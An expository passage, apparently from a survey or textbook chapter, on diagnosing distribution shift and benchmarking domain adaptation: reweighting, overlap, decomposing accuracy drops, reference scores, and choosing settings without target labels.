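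A domain classifier's high accuracy doesn't mean that the shift does any harm. It can recognise kitchen reviews by the word "oven", which may not matter to a sentiment classifier that relies on "excellent" and "broken". *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models in use, where detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model.

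Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect harmful shifts without target labels. They study tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as context and classify new rows without further training. Their monitor briefly fine-tunes the last part of such a model to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set from the source. These goals conflict less when the model was unsure about the new inputs than when the inputs are familiar, so an unusually low loss on the labelled set suggests a harmful shift. Across 14 datasets, the monitor detected harmful shifts at least as well as the alternatives and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Its theoretical guarantee covers only very severe shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where the team estimated it.

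### Overlap and effective sample size

Reweighting works only where the source has examples. The domain classifier can help to check this too, provided that its outputs are accurate probabilities. If it gives input x a probability π(x) of coming from the target, the density ratio is

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs in its training data. With equal numbers, a probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, 0.9 gives 9, and 0.99 gives 99. Small errors in probabilities near 1 become large errors in the weights.

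The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how unevenly the weights are spread. Five source reviews that each have a weight of 1 have an effective sample size of 25/5 = 5. Weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 4.2 also add up to 5, but their squares add up to 17.8, so the effective sample size is 25/17.8, or about 1.4. One review has 84% of the weight, so the estimated error depends mostly on whether the classifier got that review right.

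For the invented covariate shift from books to kitchen, 200 of the 1,000 source reviews have weight 0.2 and the other 800 have weight 1.2, so the effective sample size is 862. In the other direction, only 40 of 1,000 kitchen reviews contain the word and each has weight 5, which lowers the effective sample size to 600. The builder therefore has to compute the effective sample size separately for each direction.

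The effective sample size can look perfect even when the overlap is poor. Suppose 30% of kitchen reviews use phrases that no book reviewer uses, and the other 70% have the same distribution as book reviews. Every book review then has a true weight of 0.7, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full sample size. The poor overlap can still be detected because the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and a good domain classifier gives the kitchen-only reviews a probability near 1 of being kitchen reviews.

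Reweighting can't recover the missing 30%, because there are no source examples there to weight. If the classifier's error is 20% on the shared part, its error on the whole target could be anything from 14% to 44%. Collecting more book reviews won't narrow that range, which requires either target labels or an assumption about the missing part. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, state that source data are uninformative about the target without assumptions that connect the domains. They also analyse an estimator that combines labelled data from both domains. If the assumed kind of shift is wrong and the domains overlap only partly, its estimate can move arbitrarily far from the true error as the sample grows.

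Target labels would let us measure the error on the kitchen-only reviews, but not determine whether P(y|x) changed there, because P(y|x) is undefined in the source for phrases that never occur in it. Calling such a pair covariate shift therefore assumes that P(y|x) is the same in both domains for those inputs, which no amount of data from the two domains can confirm.

### Whether P(y|x) changed

Where the domains overlap and both have labels, the builder can test for a change in P(y|x). Running the domain-classifier test on inputs and labels together isn't enough because, as *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) notes, it may reject equality when only the input distributions differ.

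Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, separate the changes with the KL divergence of the target from the source, which splits in two ways:

KL(x,y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

They train one domain classifier on inputs and labels to estimate the total, and another on inputs alone to estimate KL(x). Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of KL(y|x). The exact values for the invented reviews are as follows.

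| Target | Total | P(x) | P(y given x) | P(y) | P(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Label shift | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Label shift also changes P(y|x), because a review with the word "predictable" is less likely to be negative when negative reviews are rarer overall. A builder who finds a change in P(y|x) therefore has to check the last column too before diagnosing concept shift in the narrow sense. The totals are also a poor guide to lost accuracy. They are almost the same for covariate and concept shift, but the rule loses 3.6 points under covariate shift and 10 under concept shift.

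Estimates from real data are almost never exactly zero, so Maia Polo and colleagues add significance tests. To test for a shift in P(y|x), they estimate a single labelling rule from the labelled training data of both domains. They replace the target labels in the test data with random draws from this rule, recompute the statistic, and repeat. If nine of 999 artificial datasets give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. This controls false alarms only approximately, because a poorly estimated labelling rule can make the test reject when P(y|x) is the same in both domains. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) uses permutations instead, and its excess false alarms come only from errors in the estimated density ratio. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) also depends on this ratio and sets aside a larger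 share of the data to estimate it.

A simpler check is to compare the classifier's reweighted source error with its error on labelled target data. The two should match under covariate shift. In the invented concept shift example, the reweighted error is 38% and the true target error is 48%. With 200 labelled target reviews, the measured error has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a 10-point gap is hard to explain by chance. Qiu and colleagues develop a formal test of whether an estimate that relies on an assumed shift converges to the true target error. Agreement between the two errors doesn't prove that P(y|x) stayed the same, because a change can lower the error on some inputs and raise it on others, leaving the average the same.

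### Splitting an accuracy drop into parts

A significant change in P(y|x) may account for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much each kind of change contributes. The difficulty is that they can compare the two labelling rules only on inputs that occur in both domains. They therefore define a shared input distribution C(x), which is high only where both domains have many examples:

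C(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x))

The calculation moves from source to target in three steps and measures the change in error at each one. It first changes the inputs from the source distribution to the shared one, then switches from source labels to target labels on those shared inputs, and finally changes the inputs from the shared distribution to the target one. The three changes in error add up to the total drop.

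Cai and colleagues estimate the two errors on shared inputs by training a domain classifier to predict π(x), the probability that an input x came from the target. With equal sample sizes, each source example gets the weight π(x) and each target example gets 1 − π(x). Both weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can't grow without bound as density ratios can.

Suppose kitchen reviewers use "predictable" in 4% of reviews, as in the covariate-shift row, and mean it as praise 70% of the time, as in the concept-shift row. In the shared distribution, 7.1% of reviews contain the word.

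| Inputs | Labels | Error of the rule | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 38.00% | |
| Shared | Source | 40.90% | +2.90 |
| Shared | Target | 44.45% | +3.55 |
| Target | Target | 43.60% | −0.85 |

The error first increases because more reviews lack the word, and the rule misclassifies those reviews more often. It increases again because the word's meaning changes. The last step lowers the error slightly because the word is even rarer in the target than in the shared distribution.

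Cai and colleagues tried the method on satellite images and on census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a job. The table gives the points of accuracy lost at each step.

| Shift | Source to shared inputs | P(y given x) | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 only, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
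| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The shifts in the three census cases were constructed, so their causes were known, and the largest part matched the cause each time. The parts also pointed to different remedies. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. When the training data had no one over 25, collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were only under-represented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

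The satellite results explain why an adaptation method can fail. DANN trains a neural network to produce features that make source and target hard to tell apart. For these two rows, Cai and colleagues used each network's own features as the inputs. DANN reduced the loss due to inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to P(y|x) rose from almost nothing to 5.3 because the relationship between features and labels now differed more between source and target.

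The decomposition needs enough target labels to measure accuracy, and it fails if the domains share no inputs. If they share few, the middle part describes only a small fraction of the data. The result also applies only to one classifier and one set of features. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary, so it's often safer to interpret them together.

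### How often tabular shifts are concept shifts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to many pairs. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets on income, health insurance, moving house, road accidents and taxi trips. Most domains are American states or cities. The team trained 22 kinds of model with about 200 settings each, and decomposed the performance drop for the best version of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

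They report on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of these pairs, over half of the drop came from a change in P(y|x), although the paper's introduction puts the share of pairs at 80%. For predicting income, accuracy fell by 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that drop came from the change in P(y|x). For predicting health insurance, accuracy fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and the change in P(y|x) accounted for 13% of the drop.

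Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tables because important variables are missing. For example, the same job and education can come with different incomes in places with different living costs, which the table doesn't record. They expect concept shift to be rarer in text and images, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label.

The high percentage applies to pairs with large drops, so it doesn't show how common concept shift is among milder ones. The 169 pairs also come from only seven settings, each with a single source, so they are less varied than one might expect from 169 pairs. They are still a good reason not to assume covariate shift in a table split by place. Choosing a model was also harder when P(y|x) changed. Across models and settings, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for an artificial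 age shift, but only 19% for the shift from California to Puerto Rico.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(y|x) are still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings matters more than the details of the robustness technique.

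Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three of the 15 tasks in *TableShift*. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The drop in AUC from source to target ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. They conclude that every model gets worse under shift, but they report some negative drops, so a few models did slightly better on the target.

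Loza and colleagues name the three shifts after how the data are split: label shift (home loans), socioeconomic shift (lead in children's blood) and geographic shift (voting). They don't measure how much P(y|x) changed. For the home loans, AUC can help check for changes other than label shift. It depends only on the distribution of inputs within each class, so it should stay the same under pure label shift, and any real drop must have another cause. But the source test set has only 278 loans, so a small drop could be noise.

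### Pairs for pretrained models

All of these checks compare source data with target data, but a pretrained model has also learned from other data, which may include the target domain. For the object images in Office-31 and Office-Home, Lalou and colleagues start their deep-learning methods from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from the web. A classifier that they then train only on webcam pictures has therefore also learned from many other kinds of photograph.

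The labelled data still differ between source and target, and a domain classifier will separate them as easily as before. But the unadapted score no longer measures performance on an unfamiliar domain, because the model may have seen similar examples, the test examples themselves, or the test examples with their labels. For Amazon reviews, the model could plausibly have seen the labels too, since a web page that shows a review usually shows its star rating.

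Searching the pretraining data for copies of the test examples helps when the data are public, but it misses reworded text and near-duplicates. Another option is to collect new target examples after the model's pretraining ended. Since the domain may have changed in the meantime, comparing results on the old and new examples also requires a model that never saw the old ones.

| Pretrained model | Old target examples | New target examples | Difference in points |
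|---|---|---|---|
| May have seen the old examples | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Has not seen them | 78% | 76% | 2 |

Judging by the second model, the new examples are about 2 points harder. The other 6 points are a rough estimate of how much the first model gained from having seen the old examples, assuming the increase in difficulty is the same for both models.

Tabular foundation models could provide a cleaner test of whether earlier exposure to the target domain hides the shift, because a model pretrained only on synthetic tables can't have seen any real target domain. If exposure did hide the shift, models pretrained on real data should have the smaller drop in AUC. Loza and colleagues found an average drop of 0.019 for the models they class as pretrained on real data and 0.012 for those pretrained on synthetic data. But their grouping is doubtful. They count TabFM as pretrained on real data while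 describing its training tables as synthetic, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues describe TabPFN, the other model family in that group, as trained on synthetic tables too.

Pretraining a tabular classifier on artificial data also doesn't guarantee that the target domain is new to the whole system. To use the classifier on reviews or photographs, researchers first turn them into columns of numbers with a pretrained text or image model. That model's training data may have included the target domain even if the classifier's did not.

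## Setting reference scores and tuning without target labels

Benchmarks need reference scores to show whether an accuracy of, say, 80% is good for a particular target. They also need a rule for choosing each method's settings, because a researcher who tunes on target labels gets results that users without those labels can't reproduce.

### The drop and the gap

The drop is a classifier's accuracy on held-out source data minus its accuracy on the target. The gap to target training compares two classifiers on the target test set, subtracting the unadapted classifier's accuracy from that of a classifier trained on labelled target data. The table gives both for the invented reviews, using a classifier whose only feature is whether a review contains the word "predictable".

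| Target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop in points | Target-trained accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 62.0% | 58.4% | 3.6 | 58.4% | 0 |
| Label shift | 62.0% | 80.0% | −18.0 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Concept shift | 62.0% | 52.0% | 10.0 | 60.0% | 8.0 |

Under covariate shift, the classifier loses 3.6 points because kitchen reviews are harder for a classifier that relies on this word. Training on kitchen reviews wouldn't recover any of the loss, because the rule learned from book reviews is already the best one available. Under label shift, accuracy rises by 18 points because customers are happier. Training on the target would improve accuracy only under concept shift, where the target-trained classifier labels every review positive and gets 60%.

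A model with a negative drop, meaning it does better on the shifted data, is not necessarily robust. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tests models that detect and locate faults in simulated power grids. In one task, the model predicts how far along a power line a fault lies. On one grid, its average error is 16.1% of the line's length on data like its training data and 5.2% on the shifted data. But the shifted data include only one operating state of the grid and five fault positions, so the two test sets pose different problems. Oelhaf and colleagues warn against interpreting the lower error as improved robustness.

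A trivial predictor that always answers with the average position from the training data has an error of about 31% on the shifted set. The model's error is lower, so it has clearly learned something that carries over. Finding out whether the shift did any harm would require comparing this model with one trained on similar shifted data, but the benchmark reserves those data for evaluation.

Koh and colleagues describe several comparisons for WILDS, which differ in where the training and test data come from.

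| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Mixes the shift with the difficulty of the test set |
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | The target may have too few labelled examples |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target together | Target | Much of the training data still comes from the source |

The benchmark compares each reference score with the score of a source-trained model on the target. Train-to-train, which trains and tests on the source, shows how much performance drops under the shift. Test-to-test, which trains and tests on the target, shows how far the source-trained model falls short of one trained on the target. Mixed-to-test, which trains on both, is a compromise for targets with some labelled data but not enough to train a good model alone. For uneven performance across groups, such as Amazon reviewers, the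 benchmark compares the model's score on the groups where it does badly with its average score. For molecules, where a domain may contain only a few examples, it pools the domains and splits the examples at random.

The gap compares two classifiers on the same test set, but they may have been trained on different amounts of data. With MNIST and USPS, for example, part of the gap could come from the collections' different sizes. The gap can also be negative. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) compare adaptation methods on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, and in some of their pairs the target-trained model scores below the unadapted one. They suggest that the target may have had too few labelled images or too few patients with the disease. The target-trained score is therefore a reference point that an adapted model can beat if it also learns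 from a large source.

### The same data with three classifiers

The gap depends on the classifier as well as the data. Lalou and colleagues show this with simulated covariate shift, using points in a plane that belong to two classes no straight line can separate. On the same data, they train logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, and XGBoost and a support vector machine (SVM) with a suitable kernel, which can draw more complex ones. The last three columns give the accuracy after weighting the source data by density estimates, by fitted Gaussian distributions and by a domain classifier.

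| Classifier | Unadapted | Target-trained | Gap | Density | Gaussian | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| SVM | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Logistic regression loses 11 points under the shift. A straight line can't fit every region, so training on the source fits it to the regions where source points are common. Density or Gaussian weights give more weight to regions where target points are common, which moves the line and recovers most of the loss. The SVM and XGBoost can fit both regions. Because covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, what they learn from the source is still correct on the target, so reweighting helps them little.

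Reweighting doesn't always help logistic regression either. Weights from a domain classifier lower its accuracy to 0.55, perhaps because they are very sensitive to errors in probabilities near 1. Of the other four reweighting methods, kernel mean matching reaches 0.84, and the rest stay at 0.80 or 0.81.

A developer who sees an 11-point gap could switch to a more flexible classifier instead of looking for an adaptation method, because the unadapted XGBoost model here does as well as logistic regression with the best of these weights. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) similarly find in *UDA-Bench* that, for images, adaptation helps less as the underlying network becomes more advanced, so a gain measured with an old network may mostly disappear with a new one.

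Another simulated shift shows why a trivial reference is useful too. Lalou and colleagues flip the target across a diagonal, so that a classifier has to ignore one direction in the data to work in both domains. The unadapted logistic regression scores 0.06. Transfer component analysis, an adaptation method, scores 0.54, which is 48 points higher but only 4 points above the 0.50 expected from guessing at random between the two classes.

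### Transfer loss and transfer ratio

Since each classifier has its own target-trained reference, a small gap isn't necessarily a sign of a good classifier. One that labels every review positive has a gap of zero, because training on the target doesn't change it. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, avoid this by comparing every method with the same baseline. Let e(S,T) be the error on target T of a method trained on source S, and let e_b(T,T) be the error of a fixed baseline trained and tested on T. Their baseline is a linear SVM. The transfer loss is

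t(S,T) = e(S,T) − e_b(T,T)

and the transfer ratio is the average over all n pairs of the corresponding quotient:

Q = (1/n) Σ e(S,T) / e_b(T,T)

The table applies these formulas to the simulated covariate shift, using the target-trained logistic regression as the baseline, with an error of 0.09.

| Source-trained classifier | Error on target | Gap to target training | Transfer loss | Error ratio |
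|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| SVM | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| XGBoost | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

XGBoost has no gap, but its transfer loss is 0.02 because logistic regression trained on the target does slightly better than XGBoost trained on either domain. On a single pair, transfer loss ranks methods in the same order as target error, since it subtracts the same baseline error from each. It is more useful for comparing results across pairs, because this subtraction adjusts for some targets being harder than others.

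The loss and the ratio can rank pairs differently. An increase in error from 2% to 4% has the same ratio as one from 20% to 40%, but the losses are 2 and 20 points. The ratio is also unstable when the baseline rarely makes mistakes. With 400 test reviews, a 2% error is eight mistakes, so four more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

A strong network can also have a negative transfer loss just because it is better than a linear SVM. The loss then reflects the network's quality as well as the effect of the shift. In a study of adaptation, it's worth reporting the same network's unadapted and target-trained scores alongside the transfer loss.

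### Why tuning is part of the result

Most adaptation methods have settings, such as how strongly to align the two domains, that can determine whether the method works at all. In simulated label shift with an SVM, Lalou and colleagues get a score of 0.85 without adaptation and 0.93 with training on the target. MMDTarS, a reweighting method designed for label shift, scores 0.86 when they choose its settings without target labels and 0.93 when they use target labels to choose among the same settings.

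Without target labels, choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out source data can select one that fails on the target. In the power-grid benchmark, Oelhaf and colleagues choose among several trained models by their validation scores on source data. For fault detection, this selects a random forest in eight of twelve cases. In several of these, the forest's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) falls to about 0.50 on the shifted data, which is no better than chance with two classes. The forest had labelled nearly everything as a fault. On one grid, the selected forest scored 0.499, while a simple rule that reports a fault when the current exceeds a threshold scored 0.916.

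A benchmark should therefore tune every method using only source labels, as a real user would have to. Lalou and colleagues do this with nested cross-validation, which keeps the data for choosing settings separate from the final test data. For a pair of Amazon categories with 2,000 reviews each, it works as follows.

1. Set aside 400 reviews from each category for testing, which leaves 1,600 in each.
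2. Split the remaining reviews again, into 1,280 for training and 320 for validation, and hide all the target labels.
3. For each combination of settings, train the adaptation method on the 1,280 labelled source reviews and 1,280 unlabelled target reviews. Use the validation reviews to compute a score that needs no target labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five random splits, average the scores, and choose the settings with the best average.
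5. Retrain with these settings on all 1,600 reviews from each category, and measure accuracy on the 400 target test reviews, now using their labels.

They repeat the whole procedure for five outer splits. Kernel mean matching has nine settings to try, so tuning it takes 9 × 5 × 5 = 225 training runs per pair. To save time, they use only one outer split for deep networks, in addition to the four-hour limit. They choose the base classifier beforehand by its accuracy on source data.

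### Scores that need no target labels

Importance-weighted validation estimates target accuracy under covariate shift from accuracy on held-out source data, with each example weighted by the density ratio w(x). Suppose a developer has to choose between the rule that checks for "predictable" and a rule that labels everything positive.

| Target | Weighted score, word rule | Weighted score, always positive | True accuracy, word rule | True accuracy, always positive |
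|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 58.4% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Concept shift | 62.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

With exact weights, the score is correct for both rules under covariate shift. Under concept shift, the word rule scores 12 points higher, but the other rule is actually 8 points better.

Deep embedded validation (DEV), from *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019), is designed to make this estimate more stable. It computes the weights from a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. It also uses a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known. Here that quantity is the weights, which should average 1. If they average 1.2 in a sample, and large weights tend to go with large losses, the estimated loss is probably too high, so DEV lowers it.

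Both scores rely on source labels, so they may favour models that stay close to the source. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023) reports results consistent with this. For one adaptation method, the model chosen by importance-weighted validation has exactly the same score as the source-only model on four of five pairs. Importance-weighted validation averages 0.707, compared with 0.724 for the source-only model, 0.828 for the best candidate and 0.80 for a weighted combination of all the candidates.

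In circular validation, the developer adapts a classifier from source to target and uses it to predict labels for the target inputs. They then treat these predictions as true labels, adapt from the target back to the source, and compare the resulting source labels with the real ones. If the predicted target labels are poor, the predicted source labels should usually match the real ones poorly too.

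But the errors can also cancel out. Suppose the first step matches the positive source reviews to the negative target reviews, and the negative source reviews to the positive target reviews. Every target label is then wrong. If the return step makes the same match in reverse, it recovers every source label, and the score is a perfect 1 even though target accuracy is 0.

Prediction entropy uses only the classifier's probabilities on the target. For one input, it is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. In bits, a prediction of 90% positive has an entropy of 0.47 and a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1. A lower average counts as better, on the assumption that good models are confident. But a classifier that calls every review positive with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the best possible value. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) also uses entropy, but computes it from the similarities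 between predictions for different target inputs.

MixVal checks whether a model's predictions are consistent when target inputs are blended. It mixes two target inputs in unequal proportions and labels the mixture using the model's own predictions for the originals. The score is the share of mixtures for which the model predicts that label. Mixtures of inputs from the same predicted class test whether that class is coherent, while mixtures of inputs from different predicted classes test the boundary between them. MixVal doesn't measure accuracy directly, because a model can be consistently wrong.

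### How well these scores work

Lalou and colleagues calculate how strongly each score correlates with target accuracy across their datasets, methods and inner splits.

| Selection score | Uses source labels | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with target labels | No | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | Yes | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | Yes | 0.56 |
| MixVal | No | 0.34 |
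| DEV | Yes | At most 0.06 |
| Prediction entropy | No | At most 0.06 |
| SND | No | At most 0.06 |

Even when one of the better validation scores, circular or importance-weighted, is close to 1, the actual accuracy can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

These correlations don't directly measure how well a score can be used to choose settings for one pair. They pool datasets, and accuracy is much higher on some than on others. A score that only separated easy datasets from hard ones could have a high correlation and still be useless for tuning. Pooling can also make a score look worse than it is. Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, can reach 4.17 with the 65 classes of Office-Home but only 0.69 with two classes, so differences in the number of classes may hide a useful relationship within each dataset.

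Lalou and colleagues also rank the scores by the accuracy of the models each one selects, which is a better test. Circular and importance-weighted validation again come out best, with no significant difference between them, and SND comes last. This agreement makes it less likely that differences between datasets explain the whole pattern. Circular validation is a reasonable default where training takes little compute, though Lalou and colleagues leave it out for deep networks because it requires training them twice.

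The next table gives average accuracies on three datasets when they choose settings without and then with target labels.

| Method | Settings tried | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon Reviews | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| CORAL | 2 | 0.73, then 0.75 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0.72, then 0.72 |
| Linear optimal transport | 10 | 0.82, then 0.88 | 0.70, then 0.71 | 0.76, then 0.81 |
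| EntOT | 9 | 0.83, then 0.88 | 0.62, then 0.68 | 0.75, then 0.81 |
| Kernel mean matching | 9 | 0.70, then 0.71 | 0.57, then 0.66 | 0.74, then 0.75 |

CORAL has only two settings to choose from, so a bad choice can't lower its score much. EntOT loses five or six points on each dataset when tuned without target labels. On Amazon Reviews, poor tuning explains only part of the negative transfer, because EntOT and kernel mean matching score below the unadapted classifier even when tuned with target labels.

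Some differences between the two sets of results do not come from tuning. DASVM, which gradually replaces source examples with target examples it has labelled itself, has only one combination of settings in the benchmark, but its Mushrooms score is 0.83 without target labels and 0.76 with them. This may be because the two averages cover different runs, since some runs did not finish. The column of average ranks is identical in the two published tables, so the accuracies are a better basis for comparison.

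### Target labels can still affect the choice

Nested cross-validation chooses settings without using the target labels, but researchers still have to decide which selection score to use. For each adaptation method, Lalou and colleagues choose the score that gives the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. They choose circular validation for 10 of the 20 methods and importance weighting for 5. They then report accuracy on the same datasets.

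This makes the reported results somewhat optimistic. Suppose six scores are equally good, and each average accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the six will then be about 1.3 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because the errors are correlated, since the scores often select the same settings and always use the same test data. The bias also varies by method, and it is absent when a method has only one combination of settings, because every score then selects the same one.

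Choosing the selection score on some datasets and measuring accuracy on another removes the bias. This invented example gives a method's average accuracy on three datasets under each of two selection scores.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70.0% |
| Score B | 66% | 70% | 71% | 69.0% |
| Score chosen on the other two datasets | 66% (B) | 60% (A) | 71% (B) | 65.7% |

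A benchmark that picks the score with the better mean would report 70%. If it instead chose the score for each dataset using only the other two datasets, the average would be 65.7%. This example exaggerates the problem because the two scores are almost equal overall but very different on each dataset. With eight real datasets, the choice would change less often. Another solution is for the builder to use circular validation for every method, as long as they decide this before seeing the results.

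A user with a new dataset can still follow the published recommendation for each method without any target labels of their own, but should expect slightly lower accuracy than the table shows.

### How benchmarks came to control tuning

Many papers that introduced adaptation methods didn't explain how they chose the settings. Lalou and colleagues checked the original papers for the methods in their benchmark and list how 17 of them handled validation. Five had no validation procedure or didn't specify one, two used cross-validation without saying whether the data came from the source or the target, and one used part of the target to tune its parameters.

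Researchers in domain generalization, where even unlabelled target data are unavailable, had the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. The paper introduces DomainBed, a test suite that compares nine methods on seven image datasets, using three ways to select a model.

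A simple way to choose a model without target labels is to pool validation data from all the training domains and select the model with the highest accuracy on it. Another is to hold out each training domain in turn, train on the others, test on the held-out domain, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy. The second method suits a developer who expects the new domain to differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other. It needs at least two training domains, so it can't be used with the single-source pairs in Lalou and colleagues' benchmark.

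The remaining option uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, but include it for reference. To limit the advantage, they allow only 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and evaluate only the final version of each model. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. The limit can make the result too low, because good settings may not be among the 20.

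When they tuned everything carefully, ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset with domains such as photographs and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite. They repeated the entire study three times with new splits and settings, which took 45,900 trained networks, because a method can also score best through a lucky hyperparameter search.

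*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that tuning on the test domain favours methods with more settings, because they have more ways to fit it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy requires knowing each example's group, which is unfair if the method is supposed to work without that knowledge.

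Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) did a similar study for adaptation in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check*. They found that the differences between most methods were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, and that choosing a model without using target labels often lowered accuracy more than switching methods did. A method's published lead may therefore depend mostly on how its creators tuned it.

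Methods are still often tuned unequally in comparisons. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model without target labels but compares it with other methods' best target accuracy, which requires target labels to find. It still reports an average improvement of 12.4% on a set of wildlife photographs. This comparison favors the other methods, so it probably understates the new method's advantage. The lead would be hard to interpret if only the new method had been tuned with target labels.

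### Choosing among many adapted models

In practice, the developer has to choose an adaptation method as well as its settings. Xiong and colleagues test this choice with ten adaptation methods and 13 selection scores on 11 pairs of medical datasets. For each method, they try three adaptation strengths and save 50 versions of the model during each training run. With nine methods available for a pair, this gives 1,350 candidates. Over all pairs and repetitions, they train more than 80,000 models.

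They find that a good model is usually among the candidates but that no score is reliable for picking it out. A score that is helpful for one method can be misleading for another. On a pair of retinal imaging techniques, one score has a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one method's models and −0.42 for another's. Comparing models from different methods is harder still. For one pair of brain-scan datasets, accuracy on held-out source data has a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.57 among one method's models, but −0.04 among the leading models of all methods.

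The same pair shows why references need the same tuning as the methods. The table gives balanced accuracy for models that Xiong and colleagues select either with DEV-N, a variant of DEV, or with target labels.

| Candidates | Selected with DEV-N | Selected with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted models | 80.9% | 88.2% |
| Adapted models from all methods | 85.7% | 93.2% |

An unadapted classifier also has settings to choose, including when to stop training. Adaptation gains about five points in either column, but it would appear to lose 2.5 points if a paper compared the adapted model chosen with DEV-N to the unadapted one chosen with target labels.

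Across the 11 pairs, the model chosen by the best selection score is on average 6.4 points below the best candidate. The gap is likely to be larger in practice, because Xiong and colleagues use target labels to identify the best score for each pair. A related paper, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough estimate of how much that helps, with results for five leading scores on seven of these pairs. Using DEV-N throughout gives an average of 81.5%, while picking the best of the five for each pair would give 83.4%.

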